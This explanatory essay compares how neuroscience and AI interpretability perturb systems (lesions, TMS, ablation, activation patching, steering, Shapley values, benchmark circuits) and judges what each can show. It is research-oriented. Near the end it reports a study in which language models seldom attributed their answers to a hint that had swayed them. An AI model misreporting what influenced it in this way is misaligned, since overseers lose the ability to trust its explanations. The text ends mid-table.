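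Fernando and Guitchounts call the behaviour "akin to a pseudo-attractor". An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system approaches from many starting points when it applies the same rule repeatedly. For example, if we keep halving a number's distance from 2, every starting number ends up near 2. A transformer applies 32 different rules once each and then stops, so its state doesn't have a long run in which to settle. Within one pass, "attractor" can therefore only mean that a group of layers brings different states closer together.

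### Basins and barriers

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for this kind of convergence in several models. They started from a natural state x and moved around a circle of states of the same length:

γ(θ) = |x| (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is the direction of x, u is a direction at right angles to it, and θ is the angle. The researchers sent the whole circle through several layers and measured how fast the output moved as θ changed. Where the output moves slowly, the layers compress neighbouring states relative to other parts of the circle. They call such a region a basin.

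Natural states lay in basins, and the output moved fastest at about 90° from them. When a circle passed through two natural states, each usually had its own basin, with a barrier between them where the output moved fast. The team also made artificial states with the same average and correlations as natural ones. These lay in basins too, but a pair of them generally shared a single basin. The height of the barrier distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

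Artificial states also tended to get shorter when passed through a layer, while natural ones got longer. After more layers, the artificial states began to lengthen too, which suggests that the model had moved them towards its natural range. Testing how later layers treat a patched state might detect patches that succeed by the wrong route better than distance did in Liu and Chen's experiments, but Finlayson and colleagues did not try this.

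They tested whether basins help with steering by pushing English text towards Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that its state landed at the bottom of the next basin. On Wikipedia text, 10.6% of the model's most likely next tokens were still non-Chinese, compared with 11.2% for the best fixed strength. On other web text, the figures were 6.6% and 8.2%. Choosing the ideal strength for every token with hindsight would have lowered the share to 4.4% on Wikipedia and 3.9% on web text, so using the basins achieved 9% and 37% of the possible improvement over a fixed strength. They didn't compare this with any other way of varying the strength by token, so some of the gain may have come from varying the strength rather than from using the basins.

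In another demonstration, the team moved the state of only the first token of a reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusal. The model refused to answer, and the states of later tokens tended to lie in the same basin without further steering. Here the network runs repeatedly, because each new token becomes part of the next input. This persistence is closer to an attractor in the usual sense, although the model may just have been continuing a refusal it had already begun.

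### Why small pushes have little effect

If we move a state gradually from its value on one input to its value on another, the output often hardly changes for most of the way and then changes suddenly. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) describe this pattern in *Activation plateaus*, where the plateaus are the stretches with little change. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that regions where the output hardly changes emerge during training and become more sharply defined with further training or in larger models, so the transformer architecture alone does not explain them.

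In 2024, Kaarel Hänni and colleagues proposed a theory that offers one explanation. If a model stores more concepts than its stream has dimensions, the concepts' directions must overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. To compute reliably, the model has to suppress these small false signals and let genuine ones through.

Suppose a network has 100 concepts at right angles to one another, and a layer filters out any concept whose signal is below 0.5. A push along one concept's direction then needs a length of 0.5 to have an effect. An even mixture of two concepts gives each 71% of the push, so it needs a length of 0.71. A random push of length 1 typically gives each concept a signal of only 0.1, so it needs a length of about 5. The theory therefore predicts that pushes along meaningful directions take effect at shorter lengths than random pushes or pushes along mixtures of meaningful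 directions.

### Testing pure directions against mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested the prediction about mixtures in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated the state at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B towards a chosen direction, keeping its length the same, and measured the response as the distance the state moved in the second-to-last layer. The breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the response passes a threshold. For directions that represent wealth and gender, the response was larger than for random directions at every angle in at least 63% of the 30 prompts.

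Comparing a perturbation with random directions is weak evidence on its own, because the result depends on how the random directions are chosen. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that the errors of sparse autoencoders did not affect the output abnormally strongly when compared with a better baseline, although they had seemed to before.

The test with mixtures largely avoids this problem by comparing each pair of directions with combinations of the same two. Let α₁ and α₂ be their separate breaking angles, and α the breaking angle for a mixture in proportions cos φ and sin φ. The researchers fitted an exponent p to

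(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

If p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. If p is larger than 2, mixtures need a stronger push than pure directions. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as strong. As p grows, this factor approaches about 1.41, which matches the 41% increase in the example with a threshold.

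| Type of direction | Average p | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 4.3% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 3.3% |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 0.8% |
| Directions in which states vary most | 2.03 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 0.5% |

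The control with randomly paired texts is particularly useful because its directions come from real states and lack only a shared concept. As the researchers rotated the contrasting directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The result for contrasting prompts also held in five other models and at several layers.

The effect is consistent but small. If either pure direction breaks through at 20°, an even mixture with p = 2.42 breaks through at 21.3°. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their directions only approximate the model's real ones, which would bias p towards 2. In a small artificial network whose true directions they knew, they found values of 3 to 3.4. They also acknowledge that plateaus could come from general robustness acquired in training, without any mechanism for correcting overlap between concepts. In preliminary attempts to find new concepts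 by searching for a high p, they found directions that did not otherwise behave like concepts. A value above 2 is therefore evidence that the network treats a direction specially, but not that the direction represents a concept.

### Tracing the effect of one training example

Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, disturb a model's weights and trace how the change spreads to other sentences. For example, they train a model briefly to replace "duck" with the arbitrary word "glam" in "A duck quacks", by minimising

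loss = log p(duck | context) − log p(glam | context)

They then check whether "glam" has also become more likely in other sentences about ducks, and whether this includes sentences where "duck" is a verb. If p is the probability before training and p′ the probability after it, the spread to another sentence is

spread = log [(p′(glam) / p(glam)) × (p(duck) / p′(duck))]

Suppose that, in the other sentence, "glam" rises from 0.1% to 1% and "duck" falls from 50% to 25%. The spread is log(10 × 2), or about 3.0.

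For a small step of ordinary gradient descent, the spread is approximately η g₁ · g₂, where η is the size of the step and each g describes how changing the weights would affect the choice between the two words in one of the sentences. Training on one sentence therefore affects another to the extent that the same changes in the weights would alter both. (Rozner and Shain use a training method that scales each weight's change separately, so the formula is only a rough guide to their results.)

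In one experiment, researchers studied the ending "-er", which makes a comparative in "taller" and a noun in "teacher". They trained RoBERTa-large, a model that fills gaps in text, to drop the ending in one sentence, then measured how much this change spread to other sentences in a set of 98. It spread more within each use of "-er" than between the two. The amount of spread distinguished same-use pairs from different-use pairs with a score of 0.89 in the trained model, but only 0.52 in the same architecture with random weights, where the change spread only between words that shared tokens.

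This control matters because methods that search for a hypothesised variable can find one even in untrained networks, as Sutter and colleagues showed for flexible maps. Rozner and Shain do not specify which use of "-er" a sentence contains, so their method is less likely to create the distinction itself. A simple comparison of activations did slightly better, at 0.893, when they chose the best layer after seeing the results, but worse, at 0.657, in the last layer. However, similarities in activations may not affect what the model does.

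The experimenter still chooses which word to replace and which sentences to compare. Words made of several tokens also complicate the results. Because the method changes the weights, it shows which sentences the model treats alike when it learns. The model may process those sentences differently when its weights are fixed.

### Structure in the network or in the measure

The mixture test and the tracing of a training example provide the best evidence of structure that is not an artifact of the measure. For each, the researchers repeated the calculation with random directions or random weights, where the structure should have been absent, and the effect almost vanished. The artificial states serve as a similar control for the barriers between natural states.

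These successes concern particular directions, states or word endings, whereas PCI aims to describe how a whole system is organised. None of the experiments provides a reliable equivalent of PCI for artificial networks. Phua's score cannot serve as one as long as it ranks an agent without memory above one whose parts share a workspace.

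## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

To check whether a method finds the right structure, researchers need to disturb a system they already understand and compare their conclusions with the correct answer. A control with random weights can't replace this test, because it can only show whether a measure finds structure where there is none.

The idea goes back to a joke about radios, which *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells. An engineer who wants to understand a radio traces its circuit. A biologist removes one transistor from each of a hundred radios and finds that they then make a peculiar buzzing noise. The transistor is evidently necessary for normal sound, but the biologist still doesn't know how a radio works.

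### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a similar experiment on the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in almost identical form, in the Atari games console. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors and their wiring, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time in the simulation and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

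| Result of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

None of the 186 transistors was designed for Donkey Kong, because the chip came out in 1975, six years before the game. The transistors form small circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Suppose that Donkey Kong is the only program tested that subtracts two numbers before drawing its first picture. Breaking a transistor needed for subtraction would then stop only Donkey Kong in the test, although it would also stop a tax program that subtracts. Donkey Kong does need this transistor in order to start, but we can't infer from that what the transistor does.

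How Jonas and Kording disabled transistors also matters, as it does in ablation. They forced each one to stay on, so a transistor that is already on throughout the start of a game would seem unimportant, even if the game could not start with it off.

Recordings were misleading too. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as a visual neuron might respond to light. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they presented as examples had no direct role in setting that brightness.

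### Is a brain easier to understand than a chip?

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He pointed out that brain circuits can take over from one another and change with learning. Evolution has also specialised the brain for particular tasks, such as spotting an angry face.

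The lesion method worked poorly even on a chip that has neither redundancy nor learning. Brains have both, but this is a weak defence of the method, because both make lesions harder to interpret. Jonas and Kording add that the chip should be easier to study than a brain because it also has only one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time.

A better defence of lesion studies is that evolution can shape a brain circuit for one behaviour over millions of years, whereas a processor has to run any program, so a part devoted to one game would be very surprising. A lesion that impairs only face recognition is therefore better evidence of a specialised part than one that stops only Donkey Kong. Even so, the damaged area might do something more general that face recognition requires more than the other tested tasks do.

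### Better tasks and finer interventions

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, object that the "behaviour" was ten seconds of a game that nobody was playing. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the game, including how the figures move, how the score changes and how the game responds to the joystick, and then look for the parts of the chip that do these things. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that even a complete recording of a played game would reveal the chip's design to someone without a hypothesis about what the chip has to do.

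Jonas and Kording largely agree that the choice of task matters. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. An experimenter can write such a program for the chip, but cannot make an animal use just one of its brain's operations, because even a simple laboratory task requires perception, attention and movement.

A more precise intervention would also help. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes setting the state of a small circuit and reading its output. For example, given the inputs 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 1 and 1, a circuit that adds two binary digits outputs 00, 01, 01 and 10, the binary numbers for 0, 1, 1 and 2. Four trials are enough to recognise addition, while a lesion of the same circuit would show only which games fail without it. But the experimenter has to know where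 the circuit begins and ends. Benster notes that we don't know what the brain's corresponding modules are, or whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules at all.

### One lesion or many

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, asked whether removing parts in combination gives a better picture than removing them one at a time. They studied a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that played Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a human player. An evolutionary algorithm had produced the network by varying its neurons and connections and keeping the versions that played best, so unlike the chip, it had no design to consult. However, it was small enough for the researchers to work out its most important mechanism afterwards.

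In the single-lesion tests, removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections had little effect. Yet cutting only one of those connections, a loop from neuron 0 back to itself, did more harm than cutting any other connection in the network.

Neuron 0 stands for doing nothing. Input neuron −4 excites it, and the loop suppresses it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes too active and the player does nothing too often. If the connection from −4 is also missing, neuron 0 stays quiet and the network plays well again. This resembles the Sprague effect, first described in cats, in which a second brain lesion partly or completely reverses the deficit caused by the first.

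To take combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. Let v(S) be the network's score when only the parts in the set S are intact. Start with every part removed and restore them one by one in some order R. Each part's contribution is the change in score when it returns, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders:

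φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

The sum runs over all orders R, n is the number of parts, and Sᵢ(R) is the set of parts restored before part i.

Suppose a system has two redundant parts, A and B, and scores 1 if either is intact and 0 otherwise. Removing one part alone doesn't change the score, so each part's contribution appears to be 0 when measured by single lesions. If both parts are removed and then restored one at a time, the first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two possible orders, so each part gets (1 + 0)/2, or one half, and together they account for the whole score.

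The table compares this system with three others. The last is a simplified version of neuron 0, in which A is the loop, B is the input from −4, and the score is 1 for playing well and 0 for doing nothing. The interaction is the joint contribution of A and B minus what each contributes when the other is missing.

| System | Single lesions (A, B) | Shapley values (A, B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
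| Needs A or B | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| Needs both A and B | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| A and B each add half | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0 |
| Loop (A) and input (B) | 1, 0 | ½, −½ | 1 |

The first three systems have the same Shapley values, although they work very differently. Single lesions and the interaction both distinguish them. Shapley values should therefore supplement single lesions rather than replace them.

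In the last row, the input gets a negative value even though cutting it alone changes nothing, because it does harm whenever the loop is missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same pattern in the real network, where the loop had the highest Shapley value of any connection and the input from −4 had a large negative one. The pair also had the strongest positive interaction. These values were estimated from a sample of lesion combinations, since 51 connections have more than two quadrillion.

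Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions are biased. Single lesions certainly failed to reveal the harmful input, but it is less clear that they ranked the neurons wrongly. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron, yet the otherwise intact network played about as well without it. Both results can be correct, because a Shapley value averages a neuron's contribution over networks that are missing many other parts. Someone who wants to predict the effect of one lesion in a healthy system needs the single-lesion result.

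A Shapley value also does not show when a part contributes, as *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* notes. The value does not reveal a mechanism either. Fakhar and Hilgetag discovered what the loop does by examining the activity of the neurons that the analysis had singled out.

In people, researchers cannot choose which combinations of brain regions are damaged. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* applies Shapley values to data from stroke patients, with the brain divided into 16 regions. Even 16 regions allow 65,536 combinations, and the data contain only those that strokes happened to cause.

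### Transformers compiled from programs

The tool Tracr can turn a simple program into the weights of a transformer. Suppose the program reports the fraction of letters so far that are x. One component marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention head averages the marks so far. For "x a x b", the results are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. Because the program determines which components compute the result, researchers can check whether an interpretability method finds them.

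Unlike most trained transformers, compiled transformers have mostly zero weights and don't store several concepts in overlapping directions. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more realistic transformers to implement known circuits. They assigned each part of a compiled program to a component of a new transformer. During training, they swapped the states of corresponding parts in the program and the transformer, and penalised the transformer if its output did not change as the program's did. They also swapped the states of components outside the intended circuit and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, those components could also help compute the output.

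The resulting collection contained 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the task about Mary and John. The researchers used 16 of the program-based models to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which patches connections and discards those with little effect, clearly did better than a method that learns which components to keep. Edge attribution patching saves time by estimating the effects of patches from gradients. Its basic form did poorly, but a refined version was competitive with ACDC. Earlier comparisons on ordinary models had been less conclusive, partly because nobody knew the correct circuits.

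Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, used an extended version of the collection to train a network to predict which connections belong to a circuit. On 16 models not used in training, its median score for distinguishing the right connections from the wrong ones was 0.946, where guessing would score 0.5. But a method trained on artificial circuits may rely on features that other models lack. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models with artificial circuits, and they know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

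### Where success may not carry over

The interaction effect, one of the main difficulties with real transformers, is practically absent from most compiled ones. It was large for the name movers in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured it in 129 compiled programs from the InterpBench repository, and in 99 of them it was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs.

This is because Tracr stores each variable in its own separate directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A patch to one variable usually leaves the effects of the others unchanged, so the effects add up. Interaction can appear when an operation combines two variables that both differ between the inputs, for example by comparing two counts. Even in the other 30 programs, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output.

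A method that examines one component at a time can therefore do very well on most compiled programs and still miss backup heads in a language model. The measurement covers only the compiled programs, and components may interact more in the more realistic models trained from them. But that training probably discourages backups too. If a component restored the original answer after a swap, the model's output would no longer change as the program's does, and the training would penalise the mismatch.

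Failure in these tests is therefore more informative than success. A method that can't find a circuit in a tidy model is unlikely to find one in GPT-2, but success shows only that the method works on systems with similar properties. Liu and Chen's planted pathways provide known answers inside ordinary trained models, but only about the planted units. A broader test would need models with known backups and interactions, so that researchers could measure how often a method misses them.

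### No answer key for the brain

Researchers cannot compile a human brain from a program or train one to implement a chosen circuit. They also have no independent description of how a brain region works, because their knowledge of it comes from the same kinds of recordings, lesions and stimulation they would be testing. They can partly check PCI against people's reports of whether they were conscious, but people can't report which circuits produced their experience.

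The best available substitute for a known answer is agreement between methods that tend to go wrong in different ways, such as the recordings, lesions and stimulation in area MT. Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest building artificial networks with the connections of a human brain, lesioning them in many combinations, and testing the predicted deficits with brain stimulation. Correct predictions would make such a model useful for choosing where to stimulate, although a different circuit might predict the same deficits.

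## Where the comparison between brains and artificial networks fails

Researchers have no known correct account of a brain to check their findings against, and brains differ from artificial networks in many other ways that affect what an experiment can show. Researchers still often describe a method from one field in terms of the other. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to judging interpretability claims, calls ablation, patching and steering "direct analogs" of techniques from neuroscience. Some of these comparisons are much better than others.

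### Lesions and ablation

A virtual lesion made with TMS and the ablation of a network component can both interrupt a task, but they have little else in common. The TMS pulse makes neurons fire and then suppresses them. It acts on tissue that may contain 100 million neurons, and the disturbance fades within about a tenth of a second. Ablation changes one chosen component for as long as the experimenter likes. The closest equivalent of the pulse in a network would be a large random vector added briefly to many components at once. A drug that silences neurons is a better match for ablation than TMS is.

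Language models can compensate for an ablation within a single forward pass. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that animals with permanent damage to motor or sensory areas are often unimpaired or recover within days. *The Neuroscience Lens* claims that a lesioned brain cannot adapt to the damage and that an ablated model never gets the chance to, but neither claim is right in general.

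*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents the silenced songbirds and self-repair in language models as similar cases. In both, the measured effect depends on how the rest of the system responds. But silencing Nif made it look more important for singing than it was, because HVC temporarily failed without its input, whereas self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes a closer parallel to backup heads. When researchers silenced hippocampal cells that had been active in a place where animals received cocaine, a different group of previously quiet cells immediately became active. The animals then lost their preference for the place, so fast compensation does not always preserve the behaviour.

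In a network, even the difference between removing activity and adding it becomes blurred. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put both on one scale. Take two inputs that call for opposite answers. Let m be the midpoint between a component's activations on them, and Δ its activation on the second minus its activation on the first. Replacing the activation on the first input with v then gives a dose of

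λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The dose is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal that separates the two inputs is gone, and −1 when it is reversed. For the earlier component, which outputs 11 on half of all inputs and 9 on the other half, replacing 11 with the mean, 10, gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives 2 × 10 / (−2) = −10, a reversed signal ten times as strong as the natural one. If the normal output is 9, zero ablation gives +10, which makes the signal ten times as strong without reversing it. Zero ablation of this component is therefore more like strong stimulation than like a lesion.

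### Stimulation, steering and measures of complexity

Microstimulation and steering are a better match, since both add activity and can shift choices along an S-shaped curve. But the electrode in area MT worked so well because neurons with the same preferred direction lie next to one another there. It could not have excited only those neurons if they had been scattered among others. A steering vector can change thousands of scattered activations, each by a chosen amount and in either direction.

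If microstimulation fails, the electrode may have been unable to produce the right pattern, so the failure is weak evidence that the area is irrelevant. Steering can produce almost any pattern at the chosen layer, including ones the model never uses, so a success is weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

The comparison is weakest between PCI and the response measures for artificial networks. PCI depends on a benchmark of people who could say whether they had been conscious, and no such benchmark exists for networks. Its calculation also relies on noise, because a statistical test keeps only the responses that stand out from the brain's random activity. In a network without randomness, every difference is real, however tiny, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff some other way, and that choice affects the score. Phua's version ranked an agent without memory highest, which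 shows that the formula means little without the conditions that make it useful in people.

### Why nobody can patch a brain

Activation patching has no true counterpart in neuroscience. To patch a visual area, an experimenter would have to show a person the letter A and record the state of every neuron in the area. The experimenter would then have to show the letter B, with the rest of the brain exactly as it would have been anyway, and set every neuron in the area to its recorded state.

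Researchers can copy a transformer's internal state from one run into another, but they can't do this with a brain. Electrodes record only some of the neurons, and no device can impose a detailed pattern on all of them. The brain also never returns to the same state, because seeing a stimulus leaves a memory and the person's attention drifts. Even a perfect recording would go out of date as the brain's connections changed. A transformer's weights stay fixed between runs, so a copied state affects later layers just as it would if the model had produced it in the second run.

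He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, call such swaps "often technically infeasible" in neuroscience but cite some attempts. In one, from 1988, researchers redirected visual nerve fibres into the auditory pathway of young ferrets. Rerouting the fibres permanently changes a brain area's input, while patching changes a network's internal state for one run.

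Without patching, neuroscientists lack half of the evidence that reveals redundancy. As in the "A or B" circuit, removing one of several redundant parts changes nothing, while copying in the state of one can change the answer. Someone who could only remove parts one at a time would conclude that all of them were dispensable. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that the effects of removal and copying depend on different quantities, and that neither effect generally limits the other. Neuroscientists can remove parts in combination, or imitate a "yes" state with stimulation, but they cannot measure the interaction effect as directly as researchers can in an artificial network.

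### Reruns, scale and feedback

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, lists several other advantages of studying artificial networks over studying brains in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers know a network's connections and their strengths, can record its activity without noise, and can all study the same model. A neuroscientist who reads about an interesting neuron in someone else's animal can never record from that neuron.

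Experiments on networks are much more sensitive because runs can be repeated exactly. Suppose a person answers correctly 75% of the time, and a pulse lowers this to 70%. More than 600 trials with the pulse and as many without it are needed before the standard error is half the size of the drop. For a network, running a prompt once with the change and once without it gives the exact effect on that prompt. Researchers still need many prompts, because the effect may differ between them. But they can see which prompts respond in the opposite way, whereas an average over a person's trials may hide that a pulse helps on some and hurts on others.

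Brains and artificial networks also differ greatly in scale. Olah estimates that human V1 has about 150 million neurons, while the early visual layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, have about 1,000. The network needs fewer neurons because it reuses the same ones at every position in the image. Researchers can therefore examine each neuron individually, which they cannot do in a brain with a magnetic pulse.

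Feedback further complicates the interpretation. Hu and colleagues describe another part of the experiment, in which researchers silenced the premotor cortex of mice. When they silenced one side, its activity recovered soon after the silencing ended, but when they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. The intact side had evidently restored the other, so the silenced side's response depended partly on tissue the researchers had left alone.

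Within one pass of a transformer, later layers cannot restore activity in earlier ones. Researchers can use this as a control. If a change in layer 20 seems to affect layer 10 in the same pass, something is wrong with the experiment.

### Plasticity, side effects and recordings

The result of a lesion in a brain depends on when researchers measure it, because neurons adjust over hours or days. An ablated model with fixed weights gives the same result whenever they measure it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is not a response to damage.

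Researchers studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers gradually weakened or reversed the signal in these neurons and measured the contribution of 81 later components. If a component were a backup that switched on only after the signal was lost, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, the contributions of 68 components changed roughly linearly with the size of the change to the signal, and lines fitted to three sizes of change predicted the responses to sizes in between. Of these 68 components, 52 had been working against the signal all along, so weakening the signal also weakened their opposition, which looked like repair.

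This explanation fits the negative heads in GPT-2 small, but it may not cover all self-repair. It also differs from what happened in the finches, whose neurons changed after the loss. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsity, and the relationship was linear only within the natural range.

Brain stimulation also affects the body. Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current through the scalp, and hundreds of experiments have used it to alter thinking. Majdi, Asamoah and Mc Laughlin (2023), in *Reinterpreting published tDCS results*, point to evidence that some of its effects come from nerves in the scalp, which the standard sham does not control for. With TMS, researchers can stimulate a second site as a control, but *Use of transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) for studying cognitive control* recommends that it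 be at least 1.5 to 2 centimetres from the target and outside the network that the task uses. Only one of the depression studies it reviews used such a control. *Chronometric TMS-fMRI of personalized left dorsolateral prefrontal target* instead kept the pulses and the site the same and varied the timing and the task, so the click and tap of the pulses were identical in every condition.

Artificial networks don't hear a click or feel a sensation on the scalp, as people do during transcranial magnetic stimulation, but an intervention on a network can still have effects unrelated to the hypothesis, such as pushing the model's activations out of their natural range. Adding a random vector of the same size partly controls for these effects, as sham stimulation does for the click.

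Full recordings help researchers check how an intervention produces its effect, but less than one might expect. He and colleagues note that many kinds of information can be read from activity all over a mouse's brain, and it is often unclear whether the animal uses the information in a given place. The same is true of networks. The main benefit of full recordings may be for testing methods. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard analyses work, and should try them on artificial networks first.

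### What neuroscientists have that interpretability researchers lack

Brains have an anatomy that researchers can study before they perturb it. *The Neuroscience Lens* cites a map of 180 cortical areas, based on 210 people, whose borders lie where several kinds of evidence agree, including structure, function and connections. A neuroscientist can therefore choose an area on independent grounds and test what it does. A transformer has layers and heads, but its designers chose these divisions without knowing what the trained model would do with them. Researchers often find the parts of a circuit by patching and then test the circuit with more patching, so an error in the method can affect both steps.

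Biological neurons also come in types that differ in shape, chemistry and connections, and some techniques can target a single type. All the neurons in an MLP layer follow the same formula, so researchers can tell them apart only by their weights and activity. He and colleagues suggest that brains may also be more modular than artificial networks, if the brain's learning rules act more locally. This is speculative, but greater modularity would make it easier to assign functions to places in the brain.

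People can also say what they experience. Language models produce reports too, but these can be badly wrong about what influenced the model. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a hint naming a wrong answer made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Yet three of the four models tested attributed their answer to the hint in at most 1.8% of their explanations. People also misjudge why they chose something, but PCI relies on a simpler report of whether they experienced anything at all.

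### The methods side by side

The table lists the most typical errors of each method. A false positive here is a result that seems to support a false claim, and a false negative is a result that seems to count against a true one.

| Method | What is disturbed | What is read out | Claims it can support | Main false positive | Main false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickering light | The visual pathway, through the eyes | Reported patterns | Global organisation | Another circuit produces the same pattern | The pattern is too fine for a scanner to detect |
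| TMS during a task | Several square centimetres of cortex | Accuracy or speed | Involvement | The pulse acts through a connected region | The pulse is too weak or badly timed |
| TMS with EEG, including PCI | Several square centimetres of cortex | Spread or complexity of the response | Influence between regions, global organisation | The brain responds to the click or tap | The pulse lands on damaged tissue |
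| Lesion or silencing drug | A brain region | Behaviour | Involvement, necessity | Other regions fail without their usual input | Other regions take over |
| Microstimulation | A small group of neurons | Choices, movements or reports | Sufficiency, and content if combined with recordings | The current acts through other tissue | The current cannot produce the right pattern |
| Ablation | A component's output | Logits or accuracy | Involvement, necessity | The replacement inserts false information | Self-repair or redundancy |
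| Activation patching | A component's state, or part of it | Logit difference | Sufficiency, necessity, and content if the donors vary | The patch uses a hidden pathway | Backups, or a state that is the same in both runs |
| Steering | Activations along one direction | The model's answers | Sufficiency | The model does not normally use the direction | The strength or layer is wrong |
| Response measures in networks | Internal states, inputs or weights | Later states or other outputs | Limited claims about global organisation | The formula creates the pattern | The measure is too coarse |

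Support for necessity or sufficiency is always relative to the context of the experiment, such as the state of the other parts.

### Can neuroscience's tests be carried over?

*The Neuroscience Lens* holds that neuroscientists' tests for causal claims apply to artificial networks "without modification". It lists five: necessity, sufficiency, specificity, consistency and control of confounds. Its most useful recommendation is to test specificity by ablating several circuits in turn and measuring performance on several tasks each time. If each circuit matters mainly for its own task, the result is a double dissociation on a larger scale. If ablating one circuit harms performance on every task, that circuit may just be a bottleneck.

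It also proposes testing the relationship in reverse, by training a model to lose a behaviour and checking whether the supposed components change. Few researchers have tried this. A change would suggest that the components are involved in the behaviour, but training can suppress a behaviour elsewhere and leave the original mechanism intact.

Others doubt that a list of tests is enough. Among them, He and colleagues recommend the three levels of analysis proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. The first level is what a system computes, which for a cash register is addition. The second is how it does so, for instance by adding the last digits and carrying a one. The third is the machinery, such as gears or a chip. Most interpretability research concerns the machinery, and He and colleagues think researchers should first study the behaviour more carefully. Hu and colleagues add that the choice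 of unit, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction, is a hypothesis, because a method that examines heads will produce results about heads even if the computation is organised in some other way.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour. In medicine, a map of causes can show where to treat, as it has with deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. But in language models, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where patching locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit to change it, a result cited in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026).

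Joshi and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic view that interpretability should be judged by results on well-chosen practical tests. They reply that success on such a test supports a claim about the mechanism only if it rules out other mechanisms that would pass the same test but fail at the real goal.

### Grading the evidence for the name movers

Neuroscientists grade brain-mapping methods using criteria adapted from the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, whose work helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer. A method earns one point for each of six criteria it can check, and half a point if it can check reversibility. Scanning a resting brain scores 0, targeted stimulation scores 5½, and a combination of causal methods scores the full 6½. The same criteria can be applied to a single finding, such as the claim that the name movers in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output.

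| Criterion | Points | Evidence for the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| The cause comes before the effect | 1 | Automatic, because heads run before the output |
| A clear comparison with no intervention | 1 | Automatic, because the model can run unchanged |
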